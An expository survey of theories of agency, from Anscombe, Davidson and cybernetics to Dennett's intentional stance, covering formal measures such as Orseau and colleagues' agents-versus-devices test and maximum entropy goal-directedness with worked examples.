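# Where agency comes from and whether it can be measured

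## The question and the cases that test an answer

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, and agency is the property that makes it one. Human beings are the standard example, but biologists also apply the word to single cells, economists to firms, and computer scientists to programs that choose actions. These fields share no settled theory of agency, and in a report on biological agency, the John Templeton Foundation (2023) found no widely accepted model of what it is or how it arises. The report describes a film that the biologist David Rogers made through a microscope in the late 1950s. In it, a neutrophil, a type of human immune cell, crawls among red blood cells after a single bacterium, follows its zigzags, catches it and engulfs it. This looks like a chase, but people disagree about whether a cell can literally chase anything.

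Biehl (2018) points out in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that the laws of nature are presumably the same in a region of space that contains a human being and in one that does not, so something other than those laws must distinguish the regions that contain agents.

Three questions recur in the literature. What makes a system an agent? Must an agent have a layered structure, in which higher levels control lower ones? And can we measure agency with a number, so that a cat might score higher than a thermostat? Answering one question does not settle the others. A biologist could accept a definition of agency that includes bacteria and still doubt that bacteria have these layers. Two people could also agree on which systems are agents but disagree about whether a single scale can rank them.

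Agency is also distinct from some properties that often accompany it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses "intelligence" to mean a flexible capacity to solve many kinds of problem in many environments. A sponge larva that swims toward light and dodges threats has very little of this capacity but still has some agency. Consciousness is a matter of experience, so *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) separates the feeling of controlling one's actions from the fact of who did what. Free will, if it exists, requires more than agency alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* lists free agency among the refined kinds, above the plain capacity to act intentionally.

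### Agency as intentional action

Most philosophers of action since the 1950s have started from people who do things for reasons. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause rather than a reason. Someone who says "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, while someone who says "For no particular reason" accepts it but has no reason to give.

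Donald Davidson turned this into a test for agency in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Suppose someone spills a cup of coffee. They may mean to spill it. They may mean to spill what they think is tea, in which case spilling the coffee is unintentional but still their action. Or someone else may jog their hand, in which case the spill is not their action. The second case differs from the third because the person was doing something on purpose, namely emptying the cup. Davidson concluded that a person is the agent of an event exactly when what they did can be described in a way that makes it intentional. By this test, an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck* believing it is the *Tirpitz* is the agent of the *Bismarck*'s sinking.

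Davidson also held that reasons are causes, which gave philosophers what they now call the standard theory. An event is an intentional action if mental states that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view (a desire, a belief about how to satisfy it, perhaps an intention) cause it in the right way. The words "in the right way" are needed because a desire can cause the movement it would justify without the agent acting. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on the rope, and the thought is so unnerving that the climber's grip loosens. Excluding such cases remains the theory's most persistent problem. On this view, agency is the capacity for intentional action, and a system has it if it is organised so that the right mental states would produce the right movements in the right way.

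The standard theory fits people well and bacteria badly. To act for a reason, a creature needs states that represent a goal and a means, and it must be able to combine them as premises, for example "I want sugar, there is more sugar over there, so I will go there." Nothing in a bacterium obviously does this. Davidson thought that such attitudes require language, which would exclude cats as well. Whether machines qualify depends on what mental states are, which is still disputed. Daniel Dennett would ascribe beliefs and desires to anything whose behavior they help us predict, so on his view a machine can qualify easily. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists who require the right internal representations, but they have no agreed test for those.

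Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, traces the difficulty to taking human intentional action as the model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler agency. Defenders of the standard theory can fairly reply that it describes one important kind of agency and leaves room for more basic kinds. This defends the theory but leaves open the general question of what a person and a bacterium have in common that a stone lacks.

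### Purpose as the correction of error

An answer of the missing kind had already come from wartime engineering. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it began when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed looking only at how an object's outputs relate to its inputs and ignoring what the object is made of. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, such as contact with a target.

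A machine can be built for a purpose without having a purpose intrinsic to how it works. A clock serves its owner and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move toward a final state. A gun can be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have an intrinsic purpose. Its mechanism uses negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour at each moment, and signals from the goal check any output that would overshoot it.

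Rosenblueth and colleagues used this idea to explain how purposeful movement can fail. If the feedback is poorly damped, a machine that steers toward a moving light will overshoot, correct too hard, overshoot further the other way, and finally miss. They saw the same widening swings in patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, and they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback. They also graded purposes by how much prediction each involves. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

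This account covers both organisms and machines, and it requires neither minds nor causes that work backward from the future. It has two weak points. The first is that an interpreter has to supply the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and although feedback sharpens the definition, the error is still measured from a final state "interpreted as the purpose". The second is a frog's strike at a fly, which is surely aimed but too fast for any signal from the fly to correct. The 1943 paper classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, shortly after suggesting that all purposeful behaviour may require feedback.

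### Four conditions

By the 1990s, robotics and artificial intelligence had produced many definitions of "agent". In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complained that most of them relied on words like "action", "sensing" and "goal" that needed defining just as much. They took the common core to be "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in an environment, and drew three requirements from it: individuality, asymmetry and normativity. Their full definition adds that the system regulates its interactions adaptively. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues count adaptive regulation as a separate condition, which gives the four conditions used here.

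1. **A boundary.** Something must separate the system from its surroundings. A gas in a bottle fails, because the bottle does the separating. A cell passes, because it makes its own membrane.
2. **Being the source of its own action.** A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother does the work.
3. **A goal or norm.** The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body and answer to no norm, so they are not actions. Where there is a norm there can be failure. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.
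4. **Adjusting behaviour in light of the goal.** What the system does must change with its circumstances in a way that serves the norm.

The second condition is harder to state than it looks. One could ask where the energy comes from, as the 1943 paper did, but then a soaring bird comes out as passive, although it steers by small movements of its wings. One could look for statistical influence, but once in the air a diver and a person who has fallen off the same cliff are physically almost alike. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settled on modulation. Write *S* for the state of the system, *E* for the state of the environment and *Q* for the conditions that govern how they interact:

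d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)  d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)

So far the two sides are symmetric. The symmetry breaks because the system can, for some period *T*, change a part *p* of those conditions: Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*). The diver's leg muscles change the condition from "standing on rock" to "free fall", and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that whether something counts as a condition or an ordinary variable is often the modeller's choice.

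Two people can accept the list word for word and still disagree about almost every machine, because the third condition leaves open where the norm must come from. Barandiaran and colleagues require it to come from the system itself. In the basic case, it comes from what the system needs to keep existing, since its processes keep one another going (organisational closure). They say explicitly that a system which optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. Abel and colleagues illustrate the same four conditions with a thermostat, and argue that whether it meets them depends on choices the observer makes.

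### Five test cases

Every account of agency should exclude **a falling stone**, and should have a good reason for doing so. Abel and colleagues note that one can always credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, and it will always achieve that goal. Barandiaran (2025) notes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that a whispered word carrying about 10⁻⁹ joules can send millions of people to another country, while pushing the same bodies there, as one would have to push stones, would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. But a large response to a small trigger isn't enough for agency, because a spark in a powder store also produces one.

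**A thermostat** corrects an error, so it is purposeful on the 1943 account. But its owner chose the temperature, which disqualifies it on the stricter reading of the third condition. Abel and colleagues add a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens. One could still describe it as having the goal of 20 degrees. A good account should distinguish the working device from the broken one, even if it counts neither as an agent.

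**A bacterium in a food gradient** swims toward higher concentrations by changing how it rotates its flagella, the filaments that propel it. It can't detect its own position, only whether the concentration around it rises or falls over time. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that it meets all their conditions for agency, because its swimming feeds the metabolism that keeps the cell in existence. The standard theory seems to exclude it. The issue is whether a goal can exist without anything representing it.

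**A Go-playing network** can pursue victory with far more skill than a bacterium pursues sugar, but its designers chose that goal. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go and chess at championship level by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton point out that it found novel moves without human games to learn from. Once training stops and its parameters are fixed, such a network still answers each position with a suitable move, but losing a game no longer changes how it plays. Whether this counts as adjusting its behaviour depends on whether adjustment requires a change in the moves or in the rule that selects them.

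**A company** is made up of parts that are already agents. It sets targets, changes course when it misses them, and can outlast everyone who works for it. But it may not believe or want anything apart from what its directors believe and want. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk compares the intention-based notion of agency with Barandiaran and colleagues' notion, and argues that only the latter can show a group to be an autonomous agent. If that is right, whether a company counts as an agent in addition to its members depends on the definition used.

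### The mathematical vocabulary

Attempts to make these verdicts exact, or to replace them with scores, use a few terms. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A **policy** is the rule that determines a system's actions from its inputs and history. A thermostat's policy might be "heat below 20 degrees, otherwise do nothing". A policy can also involve chance. For example, a bacterium might turn with probability 0.1 when food is increasing and 0.4 when it is decreasing.

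A **utility function** gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes closer to the supposed goal. For the thermostat, it could be minus the distance from 20 degrees, so that 19 degrees scores −1 and 15 degrees scores −5. Abel and colleagues recall from machine learning that a function scoring every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour, because no action can then be a mistake. Finding a utility function that fits a system therefore doesn't show that the system has a goal.

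A **log-probability** is the logarithm of a probability, used here to score predictions. If an observer gave probability 1/2 to what the bacterium then did, the score in base 2 is −1; for probability 1/8 it is −3. A perfect prediction scores 0. If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so the two predictions together score −4. The unit is the bit for base 2 and the nat for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

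**Entropy** measures how uncertain an outcome is on average: *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome. A system that picks between two actions by tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. One that picks the first action nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and one that always does the same thing has 0 bits.

A **causal model** is a set of variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects. In a house with a thermostat, an arrow runs from the outdoor temperature to the room's temperature, another from the room's temperature to the heater, and a third from the heater to the room's temperature a minute later. An **intervention** forces a variable to take a certain value and cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. If you see that the heater is on, you have evidence that it is cold outside, but switching it on by hand warms the room a minute later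 and gives you no evidence about the weather.

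## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

Daniel Dennett asked what an observer gains by treating something as an agent, whereas Davidson looked for the right mental states inside an agent and Barandiaran and colleagues looked for processes that keep it in existence. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it does. On this view, we can attribute a goal to a system without settling where the goal comes from or what represents it. The view also suggests a way to measure agency, by scoring the predictions.

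### The three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out the thing's physical makeup and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but predicting what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

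The observer fills in the system's beliefs and desires by rough rules. The observer assumes that the system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and available through its experience, and that it has basic desires such as those for survival, food and the absence of pain. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, then revises that assumption where the system falls short. The intentional stance usually narrows the range of likely actions rather than predicting a single one. A chess player, for example, usually has many legal moves, and the stance narrows them to the perhaps half a dozen that have some merit.

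Dennett applied the strategy to clams, thermostats and apple trees, and he himself raised an objection to applying it so widely. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. If that makes the lectern an agent, everything is an agent. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. Attributing a goal is worthwhile only if it yields predictions that we did not have before.

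The thermostat barely passes this test. Its supposed belief that the room is cold has very little to do with rooms or cold, because the same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. It could be given an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition would reduce the number of other jobs the device could do and make the claim that it has beliefs about this room's temperature more substantive. Dennett sees no specific moment at which a mechanism becomes a believer, so on this view agency comes in degrees.

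Some who sympathise with Dennett's view would rather not count thermostats as agents. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which intentional terms are legitimate only when they connect episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A cat may wait by a hole, climb a shelf and dig under a shed, all to catch the same mouse, and these actions have little else in common. A thermostat fails the condition because one short mechanical rule already covers everything it does.

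### Why the pattern is supposed to be real

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians who knew enough physics could predict events on Wall Street particle by particle. They would not need the intentional stance to predict our behaviour, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat's. If agency is a matter of predictive usefulness, we seem to be agents for one another but not for the Martians.

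Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials, and the exact vibrations of his voice as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but would not see that countless other movements by other people would have had the same effect on the market. In another example, a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, confirming that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and asking him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by tracing the car through every intersection on the way, so the human's success would look like magic to it. Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact.

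In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) sharpened this with a test from the mathematics of randomness. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with some stray dots, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone finds that description. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no longer shorter.

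Dennett connects simple patterns to minds using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of moving shapes in the grid, about 10¹³ cells in size, and program it to play chess. An observer who knows the rule can predict the next position by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. If the observer recognises that thelit cells are playing chess, they can instead predict it by working out White's best move. This takes far less work, though the prediction may fail if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine.

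Much of the argument rests on this example. The physics of the grid is completely known and visible, so nobody can suspect a hidden mental ingredient, yet the description in terms of goals still yields useful predictions, which a convenient fiction would not. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns but has made people rich only by selling them, not by betting on them.

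The argument does not establish a single correct description. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Both predict her behaviour much better than chance over the years, and each treats the misses as noise. They may disagree about whether Ella will kill herself, and one of them will then be wrong, but being right once need not show that a scheme is better overall. Dennett accepts that no deeper fact need settle which scheme gives Ella's real beliefs. The test for reality also sets a low bar, since a description only has to beat the dot-by-dot list. The worry is that every pattern may count as real, as the title of McAllister (2026), *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, suggests. For a theory of agency, a description in terms of goals should do better than the mechanical alternatives, not just better than no description at all.

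### Agents against devices

If a model assigned probability *p* to what a system did, one can record that behaviour in about −log *p* units of information, so better predictions give shorter descriptions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) used this to turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation.

Some systems are easier to explain by their goals, and others by their mechanisms. One can say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but one must then explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path, and Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the mechanical description, "heat if it is too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting". The network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a Go program, reacts to each position without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it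 is still a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

The formal version sets two families of models against each other. A device model maps inputs and past actions directly to the next action. An agent model consists of a goal and a rule for pursuing it nearly optimally. Each family forms a mixture, which is a weighted average of the probabilities that its members give to the observed behaviour. Write *M*_d for the device mixture's probability and *M*_g for the agent mixture's. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

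*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves give 24 contexts, so there are 4²⁴ possible deterministic devices. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons. At each step it takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the mixture averages over all values of ε.

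Suppose a device meets the same context six times and makes the same move each time. The device mixture initially treats the four possible moves as equally likely and gives the whole run a probability of 1/84, which is a log loss of 4.4 nats. Guessing uniformly at every step would give a loss of 8.3 nats. For an agent that never errs, identifying its balloon adds at most ln 4 (1.4 nats) to the loss. Over *T* steps, the loss also includes ln(*T* + 1) because the observer did not know the error rate in advance, and ln 2 for each step where two moves were equally good.

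The table gives each family's negative log-likelihood in nats. A lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, odds of about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, odds of about 98,000 to 1 |
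| Changing balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.08 for agent |

The odds come from the difference between the two columns. For the straight run, the difference is 6.85 nats, which gives odds of *e*^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but it is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect run because the blue balloon is hard to reach and the longer trip allows more evidence to build up. A rule that takes one line to write explains the wall-follower's behaviour better than a desire to avoid walls does.

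Two of the results show how much the verdict depends on the candidate explanations. In the run where the triangle changes balloons, the agent mixture scores 30.30 only because Orseau and colleagues gave it a special prior that allows goals to change. Without that prior it scores 92.14, and the same trajectory is classified as a device's. In the random run, uniform guessing over 100 steps would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is lower, and therefore better, than either family's score. Neither description explains the behaviour, but the formula has no option for "neither", so it assigns a probability of 0.92 to a device.

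Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by calling the result a subjective probability, relative to what the observer knows and can compute. Their experiment shows that the comparison gives sensible answers when the observer has short, suitable lists of goals and rules, but not how to draw up those lists.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea from Dennett to measure how goal-directed a system is, rather than to give a yes-or-no answer. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

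The modeller starts with a causal model, picks out some variables as the system's decisions, and supposes a utility function *U*. The next task is to say what behaviour that goal predicts. Predicting perfect behaviour would be too strict, because a clumsy agent can still pursue a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could attain. For each level they take the policy with the highest entropy among those that attain it, in other words the most random way of doing exactly that well. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. Together these policies form a set Π_U. MEG is the score of whichever member best predicts the actual policy π, minus the score of uniform guessing:

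MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(*D* | Pa_D) − log(1/|*D*|) ) ]

Here *D* runs over the decisions, |*D*| is the number of options at each, Pa_D is the set of variables that feed directly into that decision, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse sees where it is, and it goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Let *U* be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, the most random policy at each level of success chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β measures how sharply the policy favours better actions: at β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The best prediction of this mouse is the policy that also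 goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, so

*e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β) = 0.8, hence *e*^2β = 4 and β = ln 2

That policy's average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for uniform guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from its goal, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

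The procedure uses a whole set of policies, rather than fixing β at 1, because the units of utility are arbitrary. With β fixed, the prediction for the perfect mouse would score −0.13, but doubling every utility would change the score to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. Letting β vary removes this dependence on units. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it leaves MEG unchanged.

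MEG provably lies between zero and the sum of ln |*D*| over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum. MEG is also provably zero whenever the decisions have no causal influence on the variables in the utility function, so nothing can be goal-directed toward the weather unless it can affect the weather.

The scale invariance also holds for negative numbers, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese still scores 0.69 with respect to getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because such consistent failure is no accident, and they note that policies that do worse than random could be given a negative score. The upper bound also means that scores can grow with the size of the problem. A perfectly reliable thermostat that chooses between "on" and "off" once a minute could score about 1,000 nats in a day, while a flawless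 chess player with thirty options at each of forty moves could score only about 136. This is because MEG measures the amount of evidence for a goal, and many easy choices can provide a lot of evidence.

Often the observer does not know the goal. MEG then takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on a chosen set of target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect three candidates: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care.

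A theorem about what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals makes this search easier. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then its MEG with respect to tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG with respect to next week's. The proof replaces any utility function over next week with one over tomorrow, by giving each state of tomorrow the average utility of the weeks that follow from it. An observer can therefore find evidence that a system has a goal without following it far into the future, but cannot tell from a high score whether the goal is an end or only a means.

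### Two experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and the squares between these corners are a cliff. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of carrying the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. They computed MEG once with respect to this reward (known utility) and once using a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best explained the behaviour (unknown utility).

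In the first experiment they degraded a good policy by making it act at random with increasing frequency ε.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

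Both scores fall toward zero as the behaviour becomes more random, as a measure of goal-directedness should. The second experiment kept the policies optimal but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

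The known-utility score drops as the goal widens, apart from a small rise at the end. When many policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the system was trying. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the policy of an agent that wants only those. The search for a utility function gradually improves its candidate but may not find the best one, so its results are lower bounds. With one goal square, for example, it found a score of 34.3, although the true reward scores 37.8.

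In the tables, a perfect policy for the one-square goal scores 37.8 against the known reward, while a policy that errs at random one time in ten scores 2.4. Few people would say that these errors removed nearly all of the agent's direction. The score probably drops so far because MEG's model policies make minor mistakes often and disastrous ones almost never, whereas these agents' random errors were as likely to take them toward the cliff as anywhere else. A low score can therefore mean that a system pursues the goal but makes different kinds of mistakes from those in MEG's model policies.

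Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, handle imperfection differently, by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. A weak agent that does its best therefore scores 1. This method requires measuring the agent's capabilities separately.

### Goals that fit anything

Nothing so far prevents an observer from inventing a goal after the fact. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a system only by its inputs and outputs, and interprets it by pairing it with an imagined environment in which a success event may or may not occur. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of success in that environment. The paper shows that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be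 trivial.

They also show that a behaviour can be the only best way to pursue some goal exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, there is a possible environment in which the first departure from it makes success impossible. A random behaviour can never be the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well. The result applies even to the lectern, since staying still is a deterministic behaviour. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents by their behaviour, and cite Orseau and colleagues' method as one that must overcome it. The proofs are in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), where the same three authors question whether behaviour can be used to separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

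A natural response is to prefer simple goals to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this does not help as much as one would hope. They split an agent into a reward function, which says what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and may do so badly. Any reward at all is then compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Three of the degenerate combinations are especially simple:

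- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- It wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and greedily does it.
- It hates doing exactly what it does, and perversely chooses whatever it hates most.

A description of any of these degenerate combinations is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. No complete account of the behaviour can be much shorter, because the behaviour can be recovered from the account, so a preference for simplicity cannot rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs assumptions about rationality that cannot be learned from observation alone.

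They were asking which goal a human being has, and the result is very damaging to that project. Dennett's reply to the lectern example still has some force when the question is whether something is an agent. "It wants to do exactly what it does" is no shorter than a list of what the thing does, and it predicts nothing that the list does not. Everything can therefore be given a trivial goal, but that goal never explains behaviour better than a mechanical description does. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework has a corresponding gap, because it identifies the permissible interpretations but offers no way to say which are better. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, where one asks whether a system does as well as anything with its limited memory or computing power could.

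If goals can refer to a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. To prevent this trivial result, MacDermott and colleagues choose target variables that exclude the actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would tell us little. Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It scores 0.69 with respect to its own movement but 0 with respect to the cheese, because it moves toward the cheese half the time and no preference about cheese predicts its movement better than a coin flip. But excluding actions helps only if the remaining variables do not reveal them. Suppose the modeller chooses as the target the end of the corridor where the mouse finishes. This is a state of the world rather than an action, but it records the action perfectly, so the score is 0.69 again.

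MEG has a related problem with the falling stone from the opening test cases. Suppose the stone's direction at each moment is its "decision", with up, down, left and right as options, and utility increases as height decreases. A stone dropped from rest always takes the uniquely best option, so it gets the maximum MEG. Orseau and colleagues can avoid this result because they compare the hypothesis "it wants to get down" with the hypothesis "it falls", whereas MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. MEG is therefore incomplete as a formal version of Dennett's view, which also requires the intentional stance to offer something that the physical stance does not. A defender can refuse to count the stone's direction as a decision, but then that judgement, rather than MEG, is what rules out the stone as an agent.

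### Lookup tables and interpreters

If MEG needs a rival mechanical explanation, it matters which explanations are allowed. A table listing the best move for each of CliffWorld's forty squares involves no planning, but following it produces exactly the same behaviour as working out the route each time. Any score that depends only on behaviour must therefore be the same for both.

Dennett would accept that a small lookup table is an agent in the same thin sense as a thermostat, because on his view being predictable as an agent is all there is to being one. He argues that tables are not a serious possibility for richer behaviour, since a ten per cent increase in the inputs or in the range of behaviour tends to increase a system's internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Brains are finite, compact and fast, so they must use some principle to generate responses rather than store them all.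 This argument is persuasive about people, but it does not rule out tables in a grid of forty squares, which is where researchers have tested the measures.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal states rather than comparing the predictions of different stances. They check whether one can consistently read those states as beliefs about hidden features of the system's surroundings, and the system as acting optimally on those beliefs. But McGregor and colleagues report that, in related work on reading internal states as beliefs, the conditions for a consistent reading are fairly weak, and a system with one such reading usually has others.

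A more general difficulty arises once the observer allows every possible mechanical rule. In theory, the ideal way to do this is Solomonoff's prior, which considers every computer program and gives a program of *n* bits the weight 2^−n. Orseau and colleagues observe that these programs include an interpreter that accepts any goal and calculates how to pursue it. Combined with an agent's goal, the interpreter is a device that behaves just like that agent. Describing the agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it as an agent, and that number is the length of the interpreter. However long one watches, the evidence for agency cannot exceed this length, which depends on the programming language and has nothing to do with the system under observation.

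Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's prior with a speed prior, which also penalises programs for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so a device with a planner inside it is penalised heavily. This fits Dennett's examples well, since recognising the chess player in the Game of Life was worthwhile only because of the calculation it saved. But the agent models are not penalised for the time they spend planning, and if every device can be redescribed as an agent with some goal, everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose to compensate by doubling the penalty on the length ℓ of a goal, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, but Dennett's view does not justify the factor of two. There still seems to be a fact about whether goals predict a system better than mechanical rules do, but only relative to an observer's computing power and background knowledge. Whether that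 leaves agency objective enough is part of the later dispute about frame-dependence.

### Scores that shift with the situation

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make the sharpest recent criticism of MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases are less damaging than others. They imagine a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and infer that the definition makes every agent goal-directed toward whatever it cannot influence. But MEG is zero in that case, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and zero is a sensible score when there is no evidence of a goal. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on what "affecting" the utility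 means. The definition settles this case too, because if every policy earns the same utility, the most random policy is the uniform one, and no behaviour can score above zero.

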